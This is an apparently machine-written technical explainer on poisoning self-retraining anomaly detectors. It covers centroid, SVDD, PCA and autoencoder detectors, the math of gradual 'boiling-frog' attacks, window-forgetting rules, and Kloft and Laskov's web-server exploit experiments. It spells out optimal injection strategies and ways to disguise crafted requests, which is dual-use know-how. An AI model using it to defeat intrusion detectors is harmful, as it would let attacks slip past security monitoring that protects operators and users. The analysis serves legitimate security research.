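# Poisoning of anomaly detectors that are retrained on new data

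## How anomaly detectors learn a normal region and why retraining exposes them

An anomaly detector learns from examples what ordinary data look like and raises an alarm at anything too different from them. Engineers use such detectors to spot network intrusions, viruses and failing machines, and like them because they need no examples of the trouble they are meant to catch. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that normal operation in a water-treatment plant is easy to record, while attacks are rare. A detector trained only on normal data can in principle flag an attack that nobody has seen before.

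What counts as normal changes over time, so operators retrain their detectors on recent data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker exploits this by sending the system data chosen so that the retrained detector will accept something it used to reject.

### The normal region

The centroid detector is the simplest case. Each observation is a list of numbers, and so a point in space. Training takes the mean of the $n$ training points,

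$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j ,$$

and the detector accepts a new point $x$ if its distance from the mean, $\|x-c\|$, is at most a radius $r$. The accepted points fill a ball around $c$. That ball is the detector's normal region: the set of inputs it accepts as normal. The method is less of a toy than it looks. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, list intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and jet-engine vibration among its uses. They also note that a kernel (a function that compares points as if they lay in a space of many more dimensions) lets the same ball trace an irregular outline around the original data.

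Some detectors aim to cover a fixed share of the data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, define the support of the data as the smallest region that contains a fixed percentage of the observed points. (Elsewhere in statistics, the word usually means every value that a distribution can produce.) A detector that uses this definition might enclose 99% of its training points and leave out the remaining 1% to keep the boundary tight.

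More elaborate detectors define the normal region differently. Support vector data description finds the smallest ball that holds the training points, except for a few that it may leave outside. *Multi-Perspective Anomaly Detection* (2021) contrasts this with the one-class support vector machine, which separates most of the points from the origin with a flat surface. The surface is flat in the kernel's space, but the boundary it produces in the original space can curve closely around the data. Both methods have an outlier allowance, η (ν in many papers), which is the largest fraction of training points that may fall outside. At η = 1, every training point has equal weight in determining the ball's centre, and support vector data description reduces to the centroid detector.

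A principal-component detector finds the few directions along which the training data vary most and projects each new point onto the flat subspace they span. The distance between the point and its projection is the reconstruction error, and the normal region is the slab around the subspace where this error is small. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. If trained on normal data, it should rebuild normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so its normal region is also the set of inputs with small reconstruction error, though no simple formula gives the region's shape.

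All of these detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, which in the centroid detector is $r$. A false positive is a normal point that the detector flags, and a false negative is a malicious point that it accepts. Raising the threshold enlarges the region, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, observes that anomaly detection needs both rates to be very low, which is hard to achieve even with untampered training data. Ozbek and colleagues trained detectors on clean records from SWaT, a testbed that reproduces a water-treatment plant, and tuned the thresholds on labelled examples. The autoencoder still missed about 20% of the attack readings, the one-class support vector machine 29% and the principal-component detector 31%. An attacker needs poisoning only for a target point, a malicious input that starts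 outside the region and that the attacker wants accepted.

### Drift, and training on what the detector has accepted

A region that a detector learns once becomes outdated as normal data change. Network traffic varies with the time of day, and the sequence of requests that programs make to an operating system depends on which applications are running. Concept drift is a non-malicious change over time in what normal data look like, though papers use the term differently. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) reserves it for changes in the behaviours themselves and calls a change in only their frequency data drift, while *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) distinguishes four cases according to which probability distribution has changed. For a detector that sees only normal data, the practical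 symptom is much the same: ordinary points start to fall outside the region. According to *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026), even subtle shifts in benign traffic often cause a sharp rise in false positives in deployed intrusion detectors.

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured how detectors perform when they are not updated. He calibrated them to flag 10% of ordinary inputs, but they flagged 19.4% on fresh test data. His data were images, text and documents, so the figure does not carry over to network traffic, but it shows that a little drift is enough to make a fixed threshold inaccurate.

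Operators therefore retrain, and then they must decide which of the new data to trust. Zha and colleagues stress that the volume of traffic makes labelling by hand impractical. The obvious shortcut is self-filtered retraining, which adds new points to the training set only if the current detector classifies them as normal. Barreno and colleagues analysed this rule in 2006 as a deliberately conservative strategy, and Kloft and Laskov also adopted it. Related methods are still in use. *ADAPT* (2025) retrains a malware detector on labels that the system itself assigns, and *ACORN-IDS* (2026) does the same for network intrusions, with the help of a small set of clean normal data. Such a set is an example of trusted reference data, which the operator knows to be free of attack points and keeps apart from the stream.

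The filter does offer some protection, and a small example shows how much. Take ten readings from a sensor:

46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54.

Their mean is 50. With a radius of 5 the normal region runs from 45 to 55. An attacker wants the detector to accept a reading of 56. If the detector retrained on everything it received, one reading of 61 would be enough, because the mean of the eleven values would be 51 and the region would reach 56. The filter throws that reading away. So the attacker sends 55, which lies on the edge and passes, and then two more readings just inside the new edge:

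| Attacker's reading | Mean after retraining | Normal region |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.00 | 45.00 to 55.00 |
| 55.0 | 50.45 | 45.45 to 55.45 |
| 55.4 | 50.87 | 45.87 to 55.87 |
| 55.8 | 51.25 | 46.25 to 56.25 |

After three readings that set off no alarm, the detector accepts 56. It now also flags 46, one of its original training points.

In general, when a detector holding $m$ points with mean $c$ accepts a new point $x$, its mean moves by $(x-c)/(m+1)$. The filter accepts only points within $r$ of $c$, so no single point can move the mean by more than $r/(m+1)$. But the filter doesn't limit the number of these shifts or their direction. Legitimate readings fall on all sides of the mean, so their shifts largely cancel, while an attacker's points all move the mean the same way and their shifts add up.

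This is gradual poisoning: the attacker injects points over many retraining rounds, each small enough a departure for the detector to accept it. Researchers often call it a boiling-frog attack. They measure its progress by the relative displacement,

$$D = \frac{(c_{\text{now}} - c_{\text{start}})\cdot a}{r},$$

where $a$ is a vector of length one that points from the original centre towards the target point. $D$ is the distance that the centre has travelled in the attacker's direction, in units of the radius. In the example it is 1.25/5, or about 0.25. How fast $D$ can grow depends heavily on whether the detector keeps all its old points or trains on a window, a fixed number $n$ of recent or retained ones.

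### Poisoning and its neighbours

Several other things can make a detector fail, and it helps to keep them apart. The usual map comes from Barreno and colleagues' 2006 paper, which the same group refined as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*. A causative attack changes what the system learns by influencing its training data; an exploratory attack leaves the learned model alone and looks for its weaknesses. An integrity attack gets malicious inputs accepted, while an availability attack produces so many errors, usually false positives, that the system becomes useless. For an anomaly detector the combinations look like this:

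| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | poisoning: move the region until it takes in the target point | mistrain the detector so that it flags ordinary traffic |
| Exploratory | evasion: disguise the malicious input so that it falls inside the region | flood the detector with junk that sets off false alarms |

Attacks also range from those that aim to get one chosen input past the detector to those for which any input will do. Moving the normal region towards a given target point is a targeted causative integrity attack.

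Evasion and poisoning can both get malicious input past a detector. An evader has to alter each new malicious input, which limits what the input can achieve, while a poisoner changes the detector and can leave the input as it is. The damage from poisoning can also last. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that when a detector keeps a buffer of old examples and replays them at each update, one corrupted example goes on influencing every later version.

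An attacker can flood the detector with junk to wear out its operators until they switch it off. This works even if the detector never retrains. Kloft and Laskov call it the "red herring" attack, but the survey by Barreno and colleagues uses that name for a form of poisoning that plants spurious features in training data.

Training data can also be contaminated by accident. Ozbek and colleagues describe how attack records enter an archive of supposedly normal data through missing labels, misaligned time stamps or careless merging of files. They imitated such mistakes by adding attack readings to the SWaT training data of eleven detectors and measured the effect on the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. Adding randomly chosen attack readings equal to 1% of the clean data reduced the score of a nearest-neighbour detector from 0.848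 to about 0.335. The principal-component detector and the one-class support vector machine lost at most 0.045 and 0.068 respectively, even at 10%. These small losses are not evidence that the two detectors resist poisoning, because the added readings did not have to pass any filter, nobody optimised them against a particular detector, and the thresholds came from clean labelled data that a real operator may not have.

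Finally, self-filtering can compound its own errors even without an attacker. Balachandran studied detectors that add the most ordinary-looking inputs to a stored bank of normal examples, which is close to self-filtered retraining. When outliers arrived in bursts and made up at most a tenth of the stream, these detectors lost on average 0.026 of AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores as stranger than a randomly chosen normal input. Detectors that instead stored the strangest-looking inputs, as examples of outliers, lost 0.163. In his tests, the feedback loop alone therefore did only mild harm to the design closest to self-filtered retraining, and it becomes a serious weakness only when someone pushes the detector in a consistent direction.

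### What the attacker can do and knows

In the standard threat model, the attacker can send new data to the system but cannot alter or delete stored data. Kloft and Laskov describe this as having "append" but not "write" permission. This model is narrower than NIST's definition of data poisoning, which covers inserting and modifying training samples. It suits a web server, where the stored records may be secure but anyone can send a request. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the detector's first centre is computed from purely innocent data.

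Barreno and colleagues (2006) assumed that the attacker supplies every new training point, which is the worst case. A deployed detector also receives honest traffic, so later work introduces ν, the fraction of new training points that the attacker supplies.

Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the features it uses and its current state. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that the strength of a security mechanism must not depend on keeping its workings secret. A defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one, and Barreno and colleagues say in their survey that they would rather overestimate than underestimate the attacker.

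The principle covers knowledge of the method, but not of the training data or the exact boundary. Kloft and Laskov concede that these may be harder to obtain, but they assume the attacker knows them too, because an attacker can often eavesdrop on the application that the detector protects and so collect much the same innocent data. That seems reasonable for a public web server. The assumption is too generous to the attacker where the traffic is out of reach, or where the system is one of a few of its kind and its features are secret. An attacker in that position must guess where the boundary lies. The filter discards points that overshoot it, and points well inside it shift the normal region less than points near the boundary would.

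Even an attacker with full knowledge may be unable to produce the ideal attack point, because it is a position in the detector's feature space that may not correspond to any actual network packet or sensor reading. Kloft and Laskov argue that an attacker can usually get close enough with moderate extra effort.

### Four ways the region can change

How an attacker can change the normal region depends on what the detector recomputes when it retrains. If it recomputes only the mean, as the centroid detector with a fixed radius does, the region shifts toward the attacker's side without changing size. Some values on the opposite side then fall outside it, which is why the reading of 46 began to raise alarms.

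If retraining also refits the radius or the threshold, the normal region can grow without excluding anything it already covered. Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed in their model partly because an attacker could also poison a learned radius.

Retraining can extend a flexible detector's normal region in one place while leaving the rest of the boundary where it was. A nearest-neighbour detector judges a point by its distance from the closest training points, so a handful of accepted points near the target is enough to make that neighbourhood look normal. Autoencoders and one-class support vector machines with a suitable kernel can develop similar local extensions.

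A principal-component detector treats points near a subspace as normal, and that subspace follows the directions of greatest variance in the training data. An attacker who adds variance along a chosen direction can rotate the subspace, even without moving the mean, until the target point lies close to it and has a small reconstruction error.

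## How many injected points it takes to shift the region

The centroid detector is simple enough for researchers to calculate exactly how many injected points gradual poisoning requires. Its region shifts without changing size, so a single number, the relative displacement $D$, measures the attacker's progress. The number of points required depends on how much each one can add to $D$.

The first calculations came from work on a virus detector. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recalls that he and his colleagues at Berkeley built a system to catch e-mail viruses without considering that malicious messages might contaminate its training data. He then studied how far such messages could mislead a detector. He analysed a detector whose normal region is a ball of fixed radius, because it was easier to analyse than the one-class support vector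 machine the system used, and hoped to extend the results later. He and Anthony Joseph published the analysis in 2006. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, still begin their account of attacks on training data with it.

### The best place for each point

A target at distance $d$ from the original centre lies $d-r$ outside a region of radius $r$. The detector accepts it once the centre has moved that far towards it, so the attacker needs a displacement of

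$$D = \frac{d}{r} - 1 .$$

In the sensor example, the target reading of 56 was 6 units from the mean and the radius was 5, so the attacker needed $D = 0.2$.

Since a new point $x$ moves the mean of $m$ stored points by $(x-c)/(m+1)$, it increases the displacement by

$$\Delta D = \frac{1}{m+1}\cdot\frac{(x-c)\cdot a}{r} .$$

The product $(x-c)\cdot a$ is the distance from the centre to $x$, counting only the part that points towards the target. For an accepted point it is at most $r$, so $D$ grows by at most $1/(m+1)$, and only one point adds that much:

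$$x = c + r a .$$

This point is where the line from the centre to the target crosses the boundary. If the point were off that line, part of its permitted distance would move the region sideways instead of toward the target.

The centre moves along the same line, so the attacker can find the new boundary and repeat the step. Kloft and Laskov call an attack greedy-optimal if it gains as much as possible at every step. Such an attack also gains the most overall if the detector retrains after each point and either keeps all its data or discards a copy of its mean. The most that the next point can gain then depends only on how many points the detector holds, so the attacker has no reason to accept a smaller gain now for a larger one later.

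The number of injected points needed depends on how many radii the region must move, so a tightly fitted region is harder to poison, as Barreno and colleagues point out. A target two units from the centre is one radius outside a ball of radius 1, but one and a half radii outside a ball of radius 0.8. The tighter ball also produces more false positives.

### When the detector keeps everything

Suppose that the detector starts with $n$ honest points, never discards anything, and from then on receives only the attacker's points. The first injected point has a weight of $1/(n+1)$ in the new mean, the second $1/(n+2)$, and the $k$-th $1/(n+k)$. After $i$ points, all placed at the boundary,

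$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The inequality comes from comparing the sum with the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n$ and $n+i$. Turned round, it gives the least effort that a displacement of $D$ requires:

$$i \;\ge\; n\,(e^{D}-1) .$$

For the sensor, with $n = 10$ and $D = 0.2$, the formula gives 2.2, so the attacker needed at least three readings, and three were enough.

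With 1,000 initial points, moving the centre by one radius takes about 1,718 injected points. The second radius takes another 4,671 and the third about 12,700, for a total of about 19,086. Each radius takes $e$ (about 2.7) times as many points as the one before, because the attacker's earlier points also count toward the centre, so each later point moves it less.

This result looked encouraging because designers of security systems want attacks to require exponential effort, but it assumes a detector that never discards old data. Nelson concedes that such a detector adapts less well to legitimate changes as its data accumulate.

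### Many points in one round

Many systems retrain on a schedule instead of after every new point. Within one round, the filter compares all arriving points with the same old region, so the attacker's best position, $c + ra$, is the same for the whole batch. If the training set grows from $M_{t-1}$ points to $M_t$ in round $t$, the round adds

$$1-\frac{M_{t-1}}{M_t}$$

to $D$. Sending everything at once is therefore a poor attack. The mean can never pass the injected points, and they all lie one radius from the old centre, so a detector that already holds some data moves by less than one radius however large the batch.

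Barreno and colleagues worked out the best way to spread $M$ points over $T$ rounds, at first for a ball that has a position but no stored data. The first injected point then carries the centre a full radius by itself, and the total displacement is

$$D = T-\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{M_{t-1}}{M_t} \;\le\; T-(T-1)\,M^{-1/(T-1)} .$$

The best attack starts with a single point, so the $T-1$ ratios in the sum multiply to $1/M$. For a fixed product, their sum is smallest when they are all equal, which gives the bound. The attacker should therefore multiply the size of the training set by the same factor in every round after the first. With 1,000 points and four rounds, the best batches are 1, 9, 90 and 900, which bring the total to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They move the centre by $1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.7$ radii. Adding all 1,000 points in one round would move it by one radius, the same as a single point.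 Adding one point per round would move it by about 7.5 radii over 1,000 rounds.

Waiting for the detector to be retrained helps the attacker because each round provides a new boundary to start from. The early batches should be small because each point added early makes the region harder to move for the rest of the attack. Nelson showed that choosing how many points to inject in each round is equivalent to stacking blocks so that they extend as far as possible over an edge, where each lower block has to balance everything above it.

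The free first radius is an artefact of starting with no data. When the detector already holds $N$ honest points, Nelson's version of the bound becomes, with $D$ in radii,

$$M \;\ge\; N\left[\left(1-\frac{D}{T}\right)^{-T}-1\right] \;\ge\; N\,(e^{D}-1) .$$

For $N = 1{,}000$ and $D = 1$, the attacker needs 3,000 points with two rounds, about 1,868 with ten and about 1,732 with a hundred. With one round, no number is enough. Having fewer rounds matters much less when the target is nearby. At $D = 0.2$, the attacker needs 250 points in a single batch, compared with 221 at best over many rounds. Retraining less often therefore limits how far the region can move, since $T$ rounds can never shift it by more than $T$ radii, but it does little to protect a target just outside the boundary.

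### When the detector forgets

A detector with a window of $n$ points discards one whenever it accepts another. If $x_{\text{old}}$ is the point it discards, the mean moves by

$$\frac{x-x_{\text{old}}}{n} .$$

The weight of a new point now stays at $1/n$ instead of shrinking. Kloft and Laskov compare four rules for choosing what to discard:

| Rule | What leaves the window | Displacement after $i$ attack points |
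|---|---|---|
| Average-out | a copy of the current mean | exactly $i/n$ |
| Random-out | a stored point chosen at random | $i/n$ on average |
| Oldest-out | the point that arrived first | linear, and faster than $i/n$ |
| Nearest-out | the stored point closest to the new one | linear in simulations, faster in more dimensions |

Under average-out, each attack point at the boundary moves the centre by $r/n$, so after $i$ points the centre has moved $D = i/n$ radii. Random-out gives the same result on average, because the expected position of a randomly chosen point is the mean. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) states the result as $E(D_i) = i/n$. With a window of 1,000, moving the centre by one radius takes 1,000 points and moving it by three radii takes 3,000. The detector with full memory required about 19,086 points for three radii.

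Oldest-out is the ordinary sliding window. Kloft and Laskov treat it briefly, noting that the attacker knows in advance which point will leave and can plan for it much as under average-out. The growth is again linear, but working through the update shows that the rule favours the attacker. The first points to leave are honest ones, which lie on average at the original centre. Once the attack has moved the centre away from there, removing an honest point tends to shift it further in the same direction, in addition to the shift from the injected point. If the honest points leave in no particular order, $D$ reaches $e-1$, or about 1.72, by the time the attacker has replaced the whole window, compared with exactly 1 under average-out. After that the attacker gains close to two radii per window.

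The following table gives the approximate number of injected points for $n = 1{,}000$:

| Displacement needed | All data kept | Average-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 406 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 694 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 1,670 |

### Why discarding the nearest neighbour does not help

Nearest-out, which replaces the existing point closest to each new arrival, seems to be a better defence. An attacker who keeps sending points to the edge of the region soon has a cluster there, so each new point replaces the attacker's own previous one. The two are almost in the same place, so the centre hardly moves, and the legitimate points elsewhere in the region stay in the window.

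The attacker avoids this by choosing which point to replace. Every stored point has a cell around it, consisting of the locations closer to it than to any other stored point. A new point that lands in a cell replaces that cell's stored point. For each stored point $x_j$, the attacker finds the location $x$ within both its cell and the normal region that maximises $(x-x_j)\cdot a$. Standard software solves this optimisation problem efficiently. The attacker then injects the best of the $n$ results, which usually lies at a corner of its cell.

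As the region moves, a cell may end up entirely outside it. No acceptable point can then land in that cell, so the honest point it belongs to stays in the window permanently and slows the attack. Kloft and Laskov's attacker therefore first evicts the points whose cells are about to leave the region, even when another replacement would gain more at that step.

They couldn't derive a formula for the whole attack, so they simulated it. They drew 100 training points from a Gaussian distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions, set the radius for an expected false-positive rate of 0.001, chose a random direction and injected 500 points. They averaged the results over ten runs. The displacement grew linearly in every case, and the slope increased with the number of dimensions until the dimensions outnumbered the training points. With few dimensions, nearest-out did about as well over these 500 points as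 keeping all the data, but with many dimensions it did worse than average-out.

A rough argument about volume explains most of this. Suppose that the cells are balls of radius $\rho$ packed tightly into a region of radius $r$. In $d$ dimensions, volume grows as the $d$-th power of the radius, so $n\rho^d \approx r^d$ and

$$\rho \approx n^{-1/d}\, r .$$

Each injected point can move a stored point by about $\rho$, so the slope is roughly $n^{-1/d}$ times the average-out slope. For 100 points, this factor is 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.56 in eight and 0.95 in a hundred. In high dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away, so replacing it moves the centre nearly as much as replacing any other point. The argument is only approximate, since it implies that the slope never exceeds the average-out slope, but in the simulated attack it did.

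Nearest-out may still be useful for data with two or three features. But the simulation measured only a greedy attack, which may not be the best one over a whole sequence of points, so its result is not a guarantee even for such data.

### The attack on real web requests

Kloft and Laskov also tested the attack on traffic from a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Berlin. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and kept a random sample of 2,950. For targets, they used 69 attack instances from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contains, as a vector with $256^3$, or almost 17 million, dimensions, and scaled every vector to length one.

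About 250 directions in that space account for 99% of the variance in 1,000 requests. Kloft and Laskov proved that the space spanned by the $n$ training points and the attack direction always contains an optimal attack point, so dimensions beyond $n+1$ don't help the attacker. But even 250 dimensions are enough, in theory, to make nearest-out nearly as weak as average-out.

In practice the attacker has to send actual requests, and finding the byte string closest to the ideal attack point is computationally intractable in general. Kloft and Laskov's attacker instead joins pieces of ordinary requests in suitable proportions. The attacker can put the result in a made-up header or in the body of a request of a type that needs no body. Servers ignore both, so they won't react to it. The requests become long, though, and an operator might notice.

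For each exploit, the experiment started from a nearest-out detector trained on 250 innocent requests and continued until the detector accepted the exploit. All 20 attacks succeeded. The displacement grew linearly, at about half the theoretical rate for average-out. Kloft and Laskov attribute this difference to the approximations. To succeed, the attacks had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the initial number of training points, or between 5 and about 88 requests.

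These numbers are small mainly because the targets were close to the boundary. In a related measurement with 1,000 training requests, the nearest exploit lay 0.058 radii outside the boundary and the furthest 0.179. This is probably partly because requests are scaled to length one, which puts them all on the same sphere, so even a very strange request can't be very far from the centre. Detectors that use unscaled quantities, such as traffic volumes, can have much more distant targets. The experiment covers only one server and exploits against software from the 2000s, so the percentages generalize less well than the straight-line growth.

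### What forgetting costs

Kloft and Laskov conclude that a poisoning attack can subvert a detector with a finite window under all four rules. A detector has to forget old data to follow drift, and forgetting lets an attacker shift the region with fewer injected points. The comparison with full memory suggests this, but the contrast between exponential and linear growth in the number of points needed is not the best reason to believe it.

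At a displacement of 0.18, roughly that of the most distant exploit, full memory raises the number of points the attacker needs from 180 to 197. The exponential formula gives a much higher number than the other formula only at large displacements, which few attackers could exploit unnoticed. Once $D$ exceeds 2, the new region no longer overlaps the original one, so the detector would flag every request that it used to accept. For most realistic targets, the two formulas give nearly the same answer for the same $n$.

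The important difference is in $n$, the number of points the detector holds when the attack begins. In a detector with full memory, $n$ keeps growing. If the Fraunhofer detector had kept all 145,069 requests from its ten days of traffic, moving it by 0.18 radii would take at least 28,600 injected points. With average-out and a window of 1,000, it would still take 180.

The weight of past data also slows a self-filtering detector's response to legitimate changes in its users' behavior. The same bounds apply, because their derivation does not assume that the points are malicious. With steady traffic and full memory, a detector that has been running for a year needs at least another 237 days of accepted data to move by half a radius, even if every request lies at the edge of the region in the direction of the drift. Real drift would take longer, because not every request would lie there. An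 average-out detector with a window of 1,000 could follow the same change after 500 requests.

Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. Doubling the window size $n$ doubles the number of points an attacker must inject, but it also halves how fast the detector can adapt, so the operator can only trade one for the other. To improve one without worsening the other, a detector would need some way to treat an attacker's points differently from legitimate ones.

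### Does the attacker ever supply every point?

All of these results assume that no honest data arrive during the attack, which Nelson calls unrealistic and Kloft and Laskov call too pessimistic. Honest points lie around the original centre and pull the region back. If the attacker's share of the traffic stays fixed below 100%, the expected displacement under average-out therefore approaches a ceiling, however long the attack lasts.

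Over a few minutes, however, the assumption may be nearly true. The Fraunhofer server received about ten requests a minute, or one every six seconds on average. The hardest exploit in the experiment needed only about 88 injected requests, and a simple script can send 15 a second. If the detector updates after every request, the attacker can finish between two legitimate requests, especially at night. On a site that serves thousands of requests a second, the attacker would need enormous bandwidth to do this.

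The retraining schedule also matters, because a detector that updates immediately is exposed to anyone who controls its traffic for a few seconds. If the same server retrained once a day, a burst of 88 requests would be mixed with about 14,500 honest ones and make up 0.6% of the day's data, so the attacker would have to sustain a large share of the traffic for as long as the attack lasted.

Legitimate data pull the region back towards its original centre only if the data themselves stay where they were. If they drift towards the attacker's target, they move the region that way too, and the attacker needs fewer injected points to cover the remaining distance.

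## Bounded updates: caps on share, false alarms and step size

An attacker who supplies all the new training data can move a windowed centroid detector as far as they like. Most attackers have to share the stream with honest users, whose data pull the centroid back towards where it started. An operator can try to preserve this effect, or can directly limit how much retraining changes the detector. A bounded update is any rule that limits how far new data can change the detector, in one round or in total. Caps on the attacker's share of the data, on false alarms and on the size of each change give quite different guarantees.

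### How honest data limit the displacement

Kloft and Laskov worked out how honest data affects the average-out rule with a window of $n$ points. In their model, each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from an honest source otherwise. The honest points have a fixed average at the original centre. Kloft and Laskov first assume that the detector accepts every honest point.

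The attacker still does best by placing each point on the boundary in the direction of the target, which adds $1/n$ to the displacement $D$. An honest point lies, on average, $D$ radii behind the current centre, so accepting it reduces $D$ by $D/n$. With each arrival, the expected displacement therefore changes as follows:

$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{1}{n}\Big[\nu-(1-\nu)\,E(D_i)\Big].$$

Here $i$ counts all arriving points, honest and malicious. At first $D$ is small and the honest points hardly resist. As the region moves away from them their pull grows, while the attacker's push stays the same, and the two balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$. Starting from zero, the recursion gives

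$$E(D_i) = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\,\right] \;\le\; \frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

however long the attack lasts. The ceiling is simply the number of attack points per honest point. An attacker who sends one point for every ten honest ones can move the region by a tenth of a radius.

| Attacker's share ν | $D$ after $n$ arrivals | $D$ after $3n$ arrivals | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
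| 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| 0.15 | 0.101 | 0.163 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.777 | 1 |

The ceiling does not depend on the window size, though a larger window makes the region approach it more slowly. A detector with full memory has the same ceiling, because its updates shrink equally for honest and malicious points as data accumulate. So does a detector that retrains from scratch each day on that day's data. Its new centre is a weighted average of the attacker's points, at $D+1$, and the honest ones, at 0, so each day $D$ becomes $\nu(D+1)$. For ν = 0.15, $D$ is 0.15 after one day, 0.1725 after two and 0.1759 after three. Once the stream includes honest data, the ratio of attack points to honest points determines how far an attack can go, while memory affects only how quickly it progresses.

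The same balance holds on average for random-out and oldest-out. It is less certain for nearest-out, where the attacker can choose which honest points to evict, and Kloft and Laskov did not prove an upper bound for that rule.

They checked the formula in a simulation with ν = 0.05, a window of 100,000 and honest points spread evenly over a disc. The displacement, averaged over ten runs, closely followed the predicted curve for 500,000 arrivals. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test the model's assumptions, because the simulated data met all of them.

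### The share that real exploits required

To reach a target that needs displacement $D$, an attacker must control a share of at least

$$\nu_{\text{crit}} = \frac{D}{1+D}.$$

Kloft and Laskov calculated this critical share for the 20 classes of exploit in their web-server data, using 1,000 innocent requests for training and a radius that left out 0.1% of innocent traffic. The shares range from 5.5%, for an overflow in the ALT-N WebAdmin program, to 15.2%, for an exploit of the WebDAV component of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 server. Five are below 10%, and the other fifteen are between 13.2% and 15.2%. The same table appears in their 2010 preprint and the journal article, but the text of both gives the range as 5 to 20%.

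An attacker can usually choose among exploits, so the lowest figure among those that would work on the server matters most to its operator.

Both versions also report a simulation of an attack aimed at the WebDAV exploit. The attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the data and succeeded at 16%, consistent with the predicted threshold of 15.2%. The journal article adds a simulation for the WebAdmin exploit, where the attack failed at 4.5% (misprinted once as 0.45) and succeeded at 6%, against a predicted threshold of 5.5%. The predictions were good for real requests, but they were tested on only one server and only the nearest and furthest exploits.

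However, an attack may still succeed below the critical share, because the ceiling applies only to the expected displacement. In any one attack the centre varies around its expected position, and the attacker needs it to be far enough out only once. With a window of 1,000 and ν = 0.14, the random order in which honest and malicious points arrive gives the displacement a standard deviation of about 0.01. The expected ceiling at that share is 0.163, and the WebDAV exploit needed about 0.18, which is less than two standard deviations higher. The simulation stopped after ten windows of traffic, and a more patient attacker might well have succeeded. A larger window does help here, because it reduces the variation. Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance goes to zero for very long windows, but at 1,000 points it still allows a standard deviation of nearly 0.03.

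The Fraunhofer server received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker could control 15% of the traffic by injecting about 2,600 a day, or fewer than two a minute. Since the ceiling equals the ratio of attack to honest points, this would hold it at 0.179. Holding it at 0.058 would take about 840 a day. At a share of 16%, with a window of 1,000, the WebDAV attack would need about 535 injected requests over four and a half hours, compared with 179 if the attacker fully controlled the data.

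Kloft and Laskov argue that reaching such shares on a highly visible site would take an exorbitant amount of traffic. If the site receives 1,000 honest requests a second, the attacker would have to send between 58 and 179 a second. Someone who controls many machines could probably do that, although the operator might notice traffic rising by 6 to 18%. On a small site, the attacker can overcome the ceiling with very few requests.

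### When the ceiling moves

The derivation assumes that the honest data have a fixed mean. If the mean moves, the ceiling moves with it. If ordinary traffic drifts 0.1 radii towards the WebDAV exploit, the attacker has to supply only the remaining 0.079, and the critical share falls from 15.2% to 7.3%. The WebAdmin exploit requires a shift of only 0.058 radii, so the same amount of drift towards it would make poisoning unnecessary. An attacker who knows that traffic changes with the time of day can wait for the hour when the honest mean is most favourable.

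The ceiling also depends on a fixed radius. Kloft and Laskov justify this assumption by saying that operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at the alarms. But a displaced region produces more false alarms, and an operator who responds by increasing the radius helps the attacker. If the radius grew by 18%, the detector would accept all 20 exploits even if its centre returned to its original position.

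The weakest assumption is probably that the attacker's share stays constant. In the recursion, ν is the probability that the next point is malicious. A low daily average therefore guarantees nothing if the detector updates after every request and a short burst can finish before honest data counteract it. The ceiling applies to such a burst only if the operator mixes it with enough honest data before training, for example by retraining once a day or by drawing training points evenly from the whole day.

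Even then, the operator can't set ν directly, because a system that could identify the malicious points could leave them all out. Kloft and Laskov call a limit on the attacker's share a passive protection and conclude that it is not enough by itself.

### False alarms and the loss of honest data

So far we have assumed that the detector accepts every honest point. But as the accepted region moves towards the target, some honest points on the far side fall outside it, and self-filtered retraining excludes them. This helps the attacker because fewer honest points remain to pull the centre back, which raises the attacker's effective share of the accepted data, and because the remaining honest points are, on average, closer to the target.

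The ten sensor readings from 46 to 54, with mean 50 and radius 5, show how much this can matter. Suppose that honest readings keep arriving in the same proportions and that the window is large enough to smooth out chance. The reading of 46 drops out once the centre passes 51. The remaining nine average 50.44, so they pull the centre back to a point that is already closer to the target. Repeating the calculation each time another reading drops out gives the following results:

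| Attacker's share ν | Ceiling if nothing is rejected | Displacement with self-filtering | Honest readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | none |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | no limit | all |

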